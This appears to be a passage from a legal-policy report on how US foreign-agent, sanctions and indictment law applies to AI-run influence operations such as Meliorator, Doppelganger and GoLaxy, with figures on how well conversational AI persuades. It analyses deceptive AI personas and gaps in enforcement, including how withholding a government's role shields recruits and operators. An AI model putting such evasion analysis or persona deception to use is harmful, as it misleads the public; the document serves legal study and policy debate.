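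4. The government has an important interest in knowing who is acting for a foreign government inside the country, even when their actions are legal.
5. The burden is small. Someone who has notified the Attorney General can say anything on any topic.
6. Failing to notify is conduct that the law can separate from the speech. The court contrasted this with *Cohen v. California* (1971), where the state punished a man solely for the words on his jacket.

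The second step is convincing as a description of the statute, but Goodman objected to the prosecution. He told the judges that the government could not credibly call it content-neutral. At the hearing, Pryor asked about a person who spoke on Israel's behalf to defend an attack on Iran, and suggested that the same duty would apply. In its written opinion, the court considers whether the law's justification depends on the content of speech, but not why prosecutors chose this group.

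The suspicion has some historical basis, and a neutral statute offers little protection if prosecutors use it mainly against unpopular opinions. Barry (2026), in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, writes that the government prosecuted the Black scholar W.E.B. Du Bois under FARA in 1951 for distributing an anti-nuclear petition on behalf of a French organisation. A court acquitted Du Bois, but the case badly damaged his career.

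The claim that notification is a small burden is also open to dispute. Judge Andrew Brasher said at the hearing, "you just have to register if you do it". Yeshitela replied outside court that he could not register as a Russian agent because he was not one. A person in that position must either make a declaration that seems false or risk a felony charge. Barry adds that FARA registration carries a stigma that can make a nonprofit lose the trust of its donors and the communities it serves. The court's point holds better for someone who knows that a foreign government is giving the instructions and prefers not to disclose it.

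Notice to the Attorney General informs the audience even less than a FARA filing does. Section 951 does not require labels, so a letter from Yeshitela to the Justice Department would not have informed his YouTube viewers. They would have seen a disclosure only if the party had also complied with FARA's labelling rule.

The defendants also argued that prosecutors never proved they knew about the duty to notify. Following its earlier decisions, the court held that Section 951 requires no such proof. It held that the same is true of a conspiracy to violate Section 951. FARA, by contrast, punishes only wilful violations. Section 951 is therefore easier to use against amateurs, who are the least likely to have heard of it. Unlike a lobbying firm, an activist group receiving a $500 donation probably has no lawyers to warn it about foreign ties.

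### Allies or agents

The defendants said they were Ionov's allies. They had held their views before they met him, and they argued that evidence they were "willing to do" what he asked did not make them his agents.

The court responded by citing a dictionary definition of "direction" as guidance. It reasoned that since the statute says "direction or control", the two words must mean different things and direction must be the weaker. The defendants might have had a better case if the statute required control, which resembles an employer's power over an employee. But people who carry out someone else's plans can be under that person's guidance even if they like the plans. In the court's view, the party's members were happy to accept direction from Ionov because they shared his ideology.

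People can believe in their work and still take direction, as plenty of employees do, but shared views make it hard to tell whether a request changed anything. Romain's protest is the clearest example of direction, because Ionov chose the target, supplied the slogans and arranged the travel. The videos about Ukraine are less clear, because Yeshitela might have made them anyway.

The appeals court did not have to settle such doubts, only to decide whether a reasonable jury could convict when the evidence was viewed in the light most favourable to the prosecution. It said it could not accept the defendants' interpretation "even if it is permissible". The decision therefore does not mean that every ally who agrees to a request is an agent. It leaves juries to distinguish allies from agents, which gives little guidance to a group deciding whether to answer an email from Moscow.

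The Fourth Circuit, whose territory includes Virginia, had taken a stricter view five years earlier. *United States v. Bijan Rafiekian* (Wynn, 2021) concerned a business partner of the retired general Michael Flynn. Their firm investigated and publicly attacked Fethullah Gulen, a Turkish preacher in Pennsylvania whom Turkey wanted the United States to extradite. The firm's nominal client was a Dutch company owned by a Turkish businessman, Ekim Alptekin.

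At trial, prosecutors argued that people become agents whenever they are willing to do something a foreign principal requests. The Fourth Circuit rejected that reading, partly because Congress had used much broader language in FARA, which expressly covers requests. The court also ruled that the foreign government must also agree to the relationship, directly or through an intermediary, so the law does not apply to "every wannabe emissary".

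Even so, the Fourth Circuit accepted that direction can be looser than an employer's control, comparing it to a client's instructions to an independent contractor. It reinstated the jury's guilty verdicts although prosecutors had no emails or calls between Rafiekian and Turkish officials and no bank records tracing the money to the Turkish state. Their evidence included a meeting with two Turkish ministers in New York, Alptekin's message afterwards that "their side" had "very specific expectations", and a newspaper article attacking Gulen that Rafiekian wrote after Alptekin had urged the firm to produce one. When the case came back, the court upheld an order for a new trial (Wynn, 2023).

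The two courts define direction in similar ways but differ over how much a group's compliance can prove. In the Uhuru case, the party's habit of doing what Ionov asked was itself evidence that it had agreed to take direction. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, prosecutors would need to show more clearly that both sides understood the arrangement. Ionov's funding and the reports his group asked for would help show this. A single favour for a foreign official probably would not be enough.

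Another defendant, Liang, was accused of reporting to Chinese officials on community groups in Boston. Liang argued that the definition of "agent" was so vague that it could catch anyone who communicates regularly with an embassy. The judge disagreed, in a ruling excerpted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, but a jury acquitted Liang in 2025. The acquittal suggests that juries can distinguish contact with a foreign government from direction by it, though only after the defendant has been prosecuted.

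### When the orders come from an AI system

These rulings are about human handlers, so how they apply to AI has to be inferred. The answer depends mainly on what the person in the United States knows.

Suppose an American activist knows that the FSB runs an online AI persona and follows the persona's instructions to hold a protest. The activist is the "individual" in the statute, and the persona is a means of communication. The Fourth Circuit accepts direction through an intermediary as long as the direction ultimately comes from a foreign government. If an FSB officer approves each task, the case looks much like Ionov's, and the activist must notify the Attorney General.

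If officers set a general goal and leave the AI system to choose the recruits and the tasks, it is less certain that the Russian government has agreed to a relationship with an activist no official has heard of. Prosecutors could argue that the government agreed in advance by setting up the system to find recruits, much as a company is bound by orders its website accepts without any employee reading them.

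A recent terrorism case offers the defence some support. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Ullah* (2026), a man had set off a bomb in a New York subway passage after watching Islamic State videos. The judges held that he had not worked under the group's "direction or control", in part because it did not know he existed. The comparison is imperfect, since the terrorism statute expressly excludes people who act entirely independently, and the videos addressed the whole world. A persona that only posts general appeals is closer to the videos, while one that answers an individual activist, assigns a task and asks for photographs afterwards is much closer to a handler.

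Foreign direction would also be harder to prove. In the Uhuru case, investigators had messages from the party members' iCloud accounts and from Ionov's, including his reports to the FSB. If the persona runs on a server in Russia, investigators may get only the American half of the conversation. They would then need other evidence that officials were behind the persona, such as payments or a pattern shared with known Russian accounts.

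**An activist does not know who is asking.** Suppose the persona claims to be an antiwar organiser in Chicago. The activist may follow every instruction, but has not agreed to act under a foreign government's direction. Ignorance of the duty to notify is no excuse, but ignorance of the foreign government's role is a defence because the crime requires that agreement. Yeshitela's remark about an instrument of the Russian government ruled out this defence in the Uhuru case.

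The law gives a state good reason to lie to its recruits. A deceived activist is hard to prosecute and has no reason to notify anyone, while the people responsible for the deception may never enter the country. AI makes the deception easier because it can maintain a persona with a false biography for months in fluent American English. Recruits who deliberately avoid learning the truth are less safe than those who are deceived, because American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely true and took care not to confirm it.

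If the persona admits to being foreign but hides its government ties, for example by posing as a private German donor, the activist is not knowingly working for a government, so Section 951 would not apply. FARA still could, as in the Tenet case, where the supposed backer was a private European financier.

**An AI system acts alone.** An AI system that opens accounts, writes posts and talks to voters without any helper in the United States is very unlikely to be an "individual who agrees" under Section 951. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that an AI system cannot be an inventor, because patent law defines an inventor as an "individual" and the word ordinarily means a human being. Section 951 also requires an agreement, and its penalty of up to ten years in prison would make little sense for software.

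Prosecutors would have to look for a person behind the system:

- The official or contractor who launched it is the obvious culprit, but probably works abroad. Section 951 requires an agreement to operate "within the United States", and it is doubtful that using an American server satisfies this.
- The American company that rents out the server or the model is within reach, but selling a service to an undisclosed customer is not an agreement to take a foreign government's direction. Its staff could also argue that the sale was a legal commercial transaction.
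- A person in the United States who registers phone numbers, pays bills or restores suspended accounts is a much better candidate, if that person knows which government the work is for.

If there is no such person, nobody has a duty to notify the Attorney General, even if the accounts reach millions of Americans.

### What a new disclosure duty could require

Congress could fill this gap by requiring disclosure when an AI system runs an account for a foreign government. Five Supreme Court decisions suggest how much disclosure Congress could require.

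The operators abroad would have the weakest claim to protection. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), American aid groups objected to a condition on HIV funding that required their foreign affiliates to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An FSB contractor in Moscow therefore has no constitutional right to pose as a mother in Ohio. But the ruling does not remove the rights of American platforms, American readers or an American who manages accounts for a foreign client.

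*Meese v. Keene* (1987) supports requiring a label on the account. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain without the government classifying them as "political propaganda" under FARA. The Court allowed the classification because the law did not prohibit, edit or restrain the films' distribution. The Eleventh Circuit cited the case to show that notification burdens speech very little. A plain statement that an AI system runs an account for a named government would be easier to defend than the word "propaganda", which Congress removed from FARA in 1995. The duty to label would not depend on what a post depicts, unlike the state deepfake laws that some courts have struck down.

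Still, *Meese* is an old precedent on which to base a new law. As Barry points out, the main rulings on FARA and free speech predate the courts' modern approach to compulsory disclosure. The most thorough is a 1972 decision by a single trial judge, about the same Irish republican fundraisers who later lost the case on FARA's definition of an agent. A court today might examine more closely whether a label is accurate and whether a less burdensome rule would be enough.

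In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and treated the law as content-neutral because it concerned a foreign adversary's control. The same reasoning could support a disclosure duty triggered by a foreign government's control of an account. But the Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. It did not decide whether the government's other concern, covert manipulation of what people see, would have justified the law by itself, and that concern matters most for AI personas.

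*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) would endanger a scheme stricter than labeling. Under the law in that case, the Post Office held foreign mail that it classed as communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The law borrowed its definition of propaganda from FARA. The Court struck down the law because people might be afraid to tell the government that they wanted such material. A label beside a post does not raise this problem, but a rule that hid foreign accounts until readers identified themselves and asked to see them would closely resemble the card requirement.

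*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) is the greatest legal obstacle to a broad disclosure duty. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets, signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", that opposed a school tax. The Supreme Court held that the state could not ban such anonymous leaflets. A foreign government posing as an American mother has no similar claim, but a platform often cannot tell its account from a real mother's. A law that made all users prove their identity, or made everyone who writes with AI disclose it, would take anonymity from many Americans so that investigators could find a much smaller number of foreign operators. Congress could protect people like McIntyre by limiting the duty to accounts with evidence of foreign government control, but foreign accounts would then stay unlabelled until someone found that evidence.

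## The Meliorator bot farm: operators outside the country

In July 2024 the US government announced that it had disrupted a network of 968 accounts on X (formerly Twitter). Many of the accounts posed as Americans, but their operators worked in Russia for RT and the FSB and ran them with custom software called Meliorator. The authorities did not describe any helper in the United States, so there was nobody to register under FARA or charge under Section 951. Prosecutors instead used sanctions and money-laundering law to seize the internet domains behind the accounts. Two months later they did the same to Doppelganger, a Russian network of fake news sites, and most of its replacement sites were online within a day.

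### What the software did

According to the Justice Department, RT's leaders wanted ways to reach people beyond television, and in early 2022 the broadcaster's deputy editor-in-chief took charge of developing software that could create false personas and run their accounts. In early 2023, an FSB officer set up a "private intelligence organization" with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members, who included the deputy editor and other RT employees, had access to the bot farm.

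American, Canadian and Dutch agencies described the software in a joint advisory, the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024). An operator chose a type of persona, and the software filled in details such as a name, location and political views, and added an AI-generated photograph for some personas. It could then post, comment, share and like as the persona. The personas with the fullest profiles were the most active, while accounts with almost empty profiles mainly liked what others had shared. The software could answer private messages but generally did not, because a conversation requires replies in real time. Meliorator therefore created and maintained a network of personas automatically, but did little of the one-to-one persuasion that newer AI systems make possible.

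The posts were not very subtle. "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis shared a video of Vladimir Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the Russian forces that had liberated them. "Sue Williamson" shared one in which Putin said the war in Ukraine was about the principles of a "New World Order". Another persona, posing as a constituent, replied to a candidate for federal office with a video of Putin justifying the invasion. A real resident of Minneapolis could lawfully have posted any of them.

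Few people may have noticed the bot farm's posts. The account that posted the "gifts" video had 23 followers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, and the FBI gave no audience figures for the other accounts.

The investigation began with a tip from another US agency. X then supplied the email addresses behind suspect accounts. Many of these addresses used domains that the operators had bought from an American company under the name of a fictitious person who appeared to be in Lithuania, but a chain of linked email accounts led to the phone number of an RT employee. RT neither confirmed nor denied the findings. According to VOA's *Russia falsely denies ties with AI-operated disinformation bot farm on X*, its press office replied that working on the farm was a favourite pastime of millions of Russians.

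### From a sanctions list to a seized domain

Abbott lived in Minneapolis only on his profile page, so prosecutors had no agent to pursue under FARA and treated the purchase of the domains as the offence. They relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and restrict dealings with the people responsible. The argument appears in most detail in the Doppelganger case, in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024):

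1. The Treasury puts a foreign person or organisation on its sanctions list. Americans may no longer supply it with goods or services without a licence.
2. Someone working for the sanctioned party leases a domain from an American company under a false name. The company doesn't know whom it is serving, but it is a crime under IEEPA to cause such a violation wilfully.
3. The payment comes from abroad. Sending money into the United States to promote certain crimes is money laundering, even if the money itself is clean, and violating IEEPA is one of those crimes.
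4. The government can confiscate property involved in money laundering, so a judge can issue a warrant for the domain.

This route has great advantages for prosecutors. They need to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and they don't have to arrest anyone. They also don't have to argue about whether a post was false or political, because the same reasoning would apply whatever the FSB had leased the domain for.

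A sanctions prosecution depends on a foreign party already being under sanctions. The FSB was under sanctions before its officers took an interest in Meliorator. In the data-centre campaign, prosecutors would have needed to find a different crime unless the Chinese contractor or its clients were under sanctions too.

The operators used the two Meliorator domains to create email addresses, which they then used to open accounts on X. Losing the domains stopped them from creating more addresses this way but did not close the existing accounts. CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* reported that the authorities had seized hundreds of accounts, but the Justice Department says that it searched them. X had already suspended a significant number of accounts before the government acted, and it voluntarily suspended the rest for breaking its terms of service. Taking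 the personas offline depended on a private company's rules and its willingness to enforce them.

The joint advisory suggested that platforms consider checking that a human runs each account, much as banks check their customers' identities. Such checks would make a network like Meliorator harder to build. But a law requiring them would raise the problem of anonymous speech that the Supreme Court dealt with in *McIntyre*.

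CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* points out that the operation had run for two years before the authorities stopped it. The Justice Department's announcement mentions no criminal charges, and seizing two domains left the developers with their skills and their employer. It is hard to tell whether Meliorator came back, because a rebuilt version would have new domains and new personas. RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, had described this routine on Russian television that February: "while they are closing them, we have already made new ones."

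### Doppelganger's replacement websites

Doppelganger is a better test of domain seizures because researchers could recognise its websites when they returned. On 4 September 2024, the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 of the operation's domains. Some hosted copies of real news sites, such as a fake Washington Post at washingtonpost.pm with the names and photographs of the paper's journalists. Others belonged to invented outlets such as Recent Reliable News. The operators spread links through fake American accounts and paid advertisements, some of them made with AI.

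Foreign direction was heavily contested in the Uhuru case, but it was easy to show here. Ilya Gambashidze, the head of a Moscow firm called the Social Design Agency, had kept notes of at least 20 meetings with the Russian Presidential Administration. Several of the notes recorded instructions or opinions from Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior aide to Putin. Investigators could also show that Gambashidze knew about the American sanctions, because FBI agents had told a relative of his, a US citizen, who then told him.

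The operators tried to hide where their money came from. They paid for many domains in cryptocurrency and for others with credit cards that American banks had issued to a company with employees in Russia. They also moved three domains to sellers in France and Japan. Prosecutors argued that these domains remained within American jurisdiction even though the sellers were foreign, because US companies ran the ".ltd" and ".work" endings and would have received part of each fee.

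Prosecutors had a second ground for acting against the cloned newspapers. The sites displayed registered trademarks, and using a counterfeit mark to mislead readers can be a crime even if the operator is not under sanctions. But trademark law does not help against an invented outlet with its own logo, and AI has made plausible logos and house styles very easy to produce.

The seizures hardly interrupted publication. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacement sites, most of which appeared within 24 hours. The replacements used the old sites' names with different domain endings and shared their tracking codes. A month after the seizures, they were publishing at about the same pace as before. All but one used Namecheap, an American company that had already leased many domains to the operation.

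Prosecutors could have tried to seize the new sites on the same legal theory. But each seizure requires investigators to trace a buyer, write an affidavit and persuade a judge, while the operators registered some of their replacements within seconds of each other. The Regulatory Review calls this kind of enforcement "reactive", and the Doppelganger case supports that description.

Still, the websites that came back online did not necessarily regain their readers. DFRLab found no evidence of widespread engagement with the new sites on traditional social media, and X had suspended many of the accounts associated with them. The cloned sites were especially dependent on such accounts because readers needed a link to a particular article. Search engines generally did not list the sites, and their main addresses led to a blank or broken page. Suspending the accounts that posted those links may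 have done more damage than seizing the domains. DFRLab did not compare engagement before and after the seizures, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### Sanctions on a centre with its own AI server

In December 2024 the Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow and its director, Valery Korovin. According to the department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the centre worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Its staff used generative AI to write false stories and distributed them through at least 100 websites designed to look like independent news outlets that confirmed one another's reports. The centre also manipulated a video to support baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

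The sanctions froze any property the centre and Korovin had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with them. This is a milder penalty for a propaganda operation in Moscow than for a bank or an exporter, particularly because the centre had built its own server for its AI tools, expecting foreign hosting companies to block it. Sanctions can stop an American company from selling an AI service to such a centre, but they cannot stop the centre from running a model on a machine it already owns.

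The Treasury also said that the GRU had paid "U.S.-based facilitators" to help with the server and the websites, but did not name them. These people are much easier to reach legally than Korovin, under IEEPA and possibly FARA or Section 951.

Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that penalties might deter more if they fell on the people who order and fund campaigns, as quoted in FDD (2025). This makes sense in principle because a contractor is easier to replace than a sponsor. Doppelganger is a discouraging precedent, though, because Kiriyenko went on to supervise it after the United States sanctioned him in March 2021 and again in February 2022. The sanctions did give prosecutors part of their legal basis for seizing the domains.

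The December sanctions did not end the wider campaign either. The centre had worked with John Mark Dougan, an American who fled Florida for Russia in 2016. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, links Dougan to Storm-1516, the operation whose French articles contained leaked AI prompts. He later appeared on a European sanctions list too. The Odessa Journal's *Storm-1516* summarises an analysis by the ratings company NewsGuard, which found that the operation overtook RT and the state news agency Sputnik in 2025 in spreading false claims about the war in Ukraine. RT and Sputnik, also under sanctions, had become less active. Sanctions may therefore have reduced Russia's open propaganda while its covert propaganda grew, although the figures cannot show that one caused the other.

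### What sanctions cannot touch

IEEPA has an exemption that matters a good deal for propaganda. The president may not use the Act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress added the exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 so that embargoes would not cut Americans off from foreign books, films and news. FARA uses a term similar to "informational materials", but for material that an agent must label.

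The exemption applies whether or not the material is true, and regardless of who made it. An American who finds one of the Moscow centre's deepfakes and reposts it because they agree with its message does not violate the sanctions, even if they know where it came from. The Treasury also cannot use IEEPA to forbid Americans to read the centre's websites. A separate exemption protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value, which may cover many ordinary exchanges on social media.

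Two federal judges applied these limits in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's IEEPA restrictions on TikTok, partly because the app carries informational materials such as videos. Congress later avoided the exemption by passing a separate statute, which the Supreme Court upheld in *TikTok v. Garland*.

The government can still act against services and payments connected to the content. Treasury regulations exclude from the exemption any material that was not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, as well as marketing services and substantive changes to existing work. The exemption therefore does not cover an American who edits the centre's articles for a fee or runs its advertising.

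The same rule probably excludes most work by an AI company, because a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks for it. If the Moscow centre opened an account with an American AI company and ordered fifty articles, the company would be supplying a new service to a sanctioned customer. If the centre wrote the articles on its own server and an American website republished them without payment or any other arrangement, the exemption would very likely apply, even if the articles were word for word the same.

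Leasing a domain is a service, and the Justice Department treats it as one, but a domain is also part of the medium through which a website transmits information. An owner could therefore object to a seizure on this point, arguing that taking the domain indirectly prohibits the material on it. The government would answer that the same articles remain lawful to import and read at any other address. To bring the challenge, however, the operators would have to come to an American court and admit that the domain was theirs, which would reveal who was behind the false name.

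### Charging people who will never be arrested

The best-known attempt to prosecute operators abroad began in February 2018, when Special Counsel Robert Mueller charged thirteen Russians and three companies over disinformation during the 2016 election. One of the companies was the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm" whose employees posed as Americans online. Prosecutors alleged that the other two, Concord Management and Consulting and Concord Catering, had funded it. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Putin, controlled both.

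The main charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States, which includes using deceit to obstruct the government's lawful work. Prosecutors argued that the defendants had kept officials from enforcing disclosure rules on election spending and foreign agents. Concord objected that the indictment did not allege a wilful violation of those rules. Judge Dabney Friedrich let the charge stand. According to Courthouse News, she ruled that prosecutors had to show only that Concord's conduct "violated a legal duty and was therefore deceptive", not that it was criminal in itself.

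This approach can apply disclosure law to people who never set foot in the country, but it still requires a duty to disclose. The Internet Research Agency had bought political advertisements, and the indictment alleged that some defendants had lied to get American visas. An operation like Meliorator, with no known agent in the country and no obvious election spending, would give prosecutors fewer grounds for alleging such a duty.

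Concord then hired American lawyers to contest the charge, which was unexpected for a Russian defendant. A company can stand trial without any of its officers present, as Code and Dagger's *'Graymail' Works for Russia* explains, so Concord could seek the government's evidence while Prigozhin stayed in Russia. In March 2020, shortly before the trial, the Justice Department moved to drop the case. *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm* (Jurecic, 2020) quotes the motion, which described a company with "no exposure to meaningful punishment" even if a jury convicted it. Prosecutors also feared that a trial would reveal sensitive investigative methods, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why US dropping charges against Russians named by Mueller report*.

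Friedrich dismissed the charge the same day "with prejudice", so prosecutors cannot bring it against the two Concord companies again. The charges against the thirteen individuals and the Internet Research Agency remained.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Just Security's *Barr Is Dismantling Charges Filed by Mueller* grouped the decision with the Department's moves to seek lighter sentences for associates of President Trump. Prosecutors already knew that Concord had no American presence when they brought the case. But its conduct in court was new, and the risk to investigative methods would have worried prosecutors under any attorney general.

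The indictment did not stop the wider operation either. Later in 2018 prosecutors charged Elena Khusyaynova, an accountant for that operation, which Prigozhin funded. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* dated the conspiracy from 2014 "until the present", several months after Mueller's widely publicized charges.

Supporters of such charges don't usually expect a trial. Even as the Department dropped the case against Concord, it defended bringing it, citing a "substantial federal interest" in exposing those who interfere and holding them accountable, Courthouse News reported. An indictment commits the government to specific allegations, which journalists and platforms can check against their own evidence. Defendants also risk arrest in any country that would extradite them to the United States. That risk might matter more to a young programmer who hopes to work abroad than to an FSB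 officer who never planned to leave Russia.

Critics answer that charges do little harm to the sponsoring state if there is no trial, and that a trial may do a lot of harm to the United States. *Yevgeniy Prigozhin Wins His Asymmetric Legal War against DOJ*, a post on the blog emptywheel, predicted that prosecutors would learn from the Concord case about the "potential blowback" of charging foreign companies. Publicity can also help a contractor impress its client. The Social Design Agency kept a file on Western efforts against Doppelganger that listed 15 publications about the operation and presented the attention as a sign that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project".

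The criticism is strongest when the defendant is a company, because a company can send lawyers to request evidence while its owners stay at home. An individual usually has to appear in person to fight the charge. Prosecutors can also expose an operation without an indictment. The 277-page Doppelganger filing made the operators' own meeting notes public without giving any of them a criminal trial in which to demand more evidence. Charges add the risk of arrest, which a company doesn't face, so prosecutors have good reason to charge the people who run an operation and leave their companies to Treasury sanctions.

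## GoLaxy: personalised persuasion sold by a private company

GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing, claimed in internal documents to have a system that profiles people online and engages them through AI personas suited to their views. Meliorator, by contrast, seldom answered private messages. Nobody has shown that GoLaxy used its system on Americans. If it did, US disclosure law would be hard to apply, because private chats leave no public post to label and a contractor, rather than the foreign government, would run the personas.

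### What the documents contain

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. That August, he and the political scientist Brett Benson described the documents in a New York Times essay, which also appeared as The Salt Lake Tribune's *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). An employee angry about pay and conditions appears to have leaked the documents, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

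GoLaxy's main product is the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis of it by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. GoPro is supposed to follow political news and opinion, identify people to target, write text in styles suited to different audiences, and publish it through hundreds of humanlike accounts run from one dashboard. GoLaxy claimed to have screened 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and found about 3,000 key actors.

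The claim about adaptive conversation is the most alarming and has the least evidence. Goldstein and Benson acknowledged in The Salt Lake Tribune that the documents include no examples of such conversations. One project planned at least 100 virtual personas that could interact in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English, but only across ten scripted scenarios. Doublethink Lab linked only four social media accounts to the company with confidence. Ohlberg (2026) writes in *Outsourcing Influence* that the accounts found so far are at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing.

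GoLaxy had trouble keeping its accounts active. To hide their coordination from Western platforms, it had to run each persona from its own device, through a stable internet address and within one time zone, which made every extra persona more expensive. According to Ohlberg, the company struggled to create fake personas on Facebook and was short of money.

Its links to the state are much better documented. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, founded GoLaxy in 2010, and the institute's deputy director chairs the company. The clients named in the documents include China's internet regulator, the government's Taiwan Affairs Office, a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan, and the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. Former US officials told The New York Times that American intelligence had information confirming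 GoLaxy's work for the security agencies.

GoLaxy denies almost all of this. It told the newspaper that it was a "purely independent commercial enterprise", had not built a bot network and had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections. After the reporters contacted it, GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website. The deletions suggest that the documents are genuine, but they don't show that the product worked as its makers claimed.

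### Profiles of Congress are not operations against it

The documents include profiles of American politicians, but accounts of them differ. The New York Times reports profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, all Republicans. Defense One (2025) refers to 117 sitting lawmakers. The Online Citizen describes a dashboard covering every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and included Democrats. These may be two separate collections, or someone may have misread the number.

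GoLaxy also claimed to track more than 2,000 American public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. It told reporters that its products relied mainly on open-source data and that it did not specially collect data on US officials. The documents do not show what the files on these people were for or how detailed they were. A file on a politician could equally support a persuasion campaign, lobbying, ordinary diplomacy or espionage.

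Former officials said the United States had seen no evidence of GoLaxy conducting influence operations there. Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy's active deployments appeared confined to the Indo-Pacific. Some later accounts overlooked this. The Regulatory Review described the system as "targeting" members of Congress, and SC Media reported that the company was using AI tools to influence American politicians.

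The evidence is stronger in Asia, though it comes largely from GoLaxy's own account of its work:

- **Hong Kong, 2020.** GoLaxy identified accounts discussing the new national security law, then pushed messages that played down public opposition to it.
- **China's Covid lockdowns.** It used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of Chinese policy, with little apparent effect.
- **Taiwan, December 2023.** Shortly before a presidential election, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. The documents leave it unclear whether GoPro generated or distributed any propaganda automatically.

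The Taipei Times (2025), citing a Japanese newspaper, reported that the documents also pointed to propaganda aimed at Taiwan's 2026 local elections and 2028 presidential election.

### The contractor in the middle

GoLaxy belongs to a large industry that grew out of Chinese officials' fear of online criticism. In 2016 a central directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to such criticism. Police forces, courts, hospitals and universities began buying software to monitor what people said about them, and many vendors now compete for the work. Ohlberg finds that even officials in small cities with few foreign connections want their suppliers to cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts.

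*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences created some of the suppliers and develops the technology they sell. These companies sell to state institutions and often to commercial customers too. A campaign against Americans could therefore begin with a purchase by a provincial office, and investigators might never find an order from Beijing.

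GoLaxy is itself a foreign principal under FARA, so an American who knowingly does political work for it would have to register even if nobody could prove that the Chinese government had asked for the work. Under Section 951, however, prosecutors would have to trace the work past the company to a Chinese government official.

### Ten thousand private chats under FARA

Suppose a Chinese province pays a Beijing company to weaken American support for arms sales to Taiwan. The company's AI system poses as a nurse in Ohio and exchanges messages with 10,000 Americans. It asks about their families and money worries, then brings up Taiwan in a different way with each person.

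1. **Is there a foreign principal?** There are two, the province and the company.
2. **Is there an agent?** The nurse is not a person and cannot be one. The company can be, since it is acting at the province's request.
3. **Is the agent in the right place?** The company's staff and servers are all in China. A prosecutor might argue that political activity happens where the readers are, but FARA's labelling rule applies only to a "person within the United States". The case effectively ends here, with 10,000 Americans deceived and nobody to register.

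Suppose the company also pays a man in Ohio to keep fifty phones online and restore suspended accounts, and he knows what they are for. Prosecutors would have a reasonable case that he must register, even if he claimed to provide only technical support, because he is helping to run a political campaign for a foreign principal. His filing would have to name the company and state how far a foreign government owns, finances or directs it.

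FARA's conspicuous statement suits a leaflet or a video but is harder to apply to a chat. A chat may run to forty messages over three weeks, and the Act does not specify whether every message needs a statement or only the first. In this case, any honest label would ruin the operation, because the man in Ohio would have to disclose that a Chinese company created the nurse.

The duty to file copies works even less well. It covers only material meant for two or more people, so it would apply to an opening line sent to everyone but probably not to a reply about one woman's medical debt. Under this narrow reading, the public file would contain 10,000 greetings but none of the persuasive replies. Reading the duty broadly enough to include those replies would put parts of private conversations on a government website, where they could embarrass the people the law is meant to protect.

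The instructions given to the AI system would be the most useful thing to disclose, since they set out the goal, the audience and the permitted lies. But FARA's filing rule covers what an agent sends to the audience, which does not include the instructions. Investigators could ask to inspect the instructions as business records if the man in Ohio had a copy.

They would first need a reason to look. A researcher can notice that fifty accounts in a public persona network use the same phrases, but here each American sees only one chat with a pleasant stranger. The messaging platform may detect a pattern in the accounts. If the company rented its model from an AI provider, that provider may have the instructions and all 10,000 conversations.

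### How well conversation persuades

The largest experiments suggest that conversation deserves separate attention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models instructed to persuade them. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models. The most persuasive model moved opinion by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A follow-up on one of the models found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained after a month.

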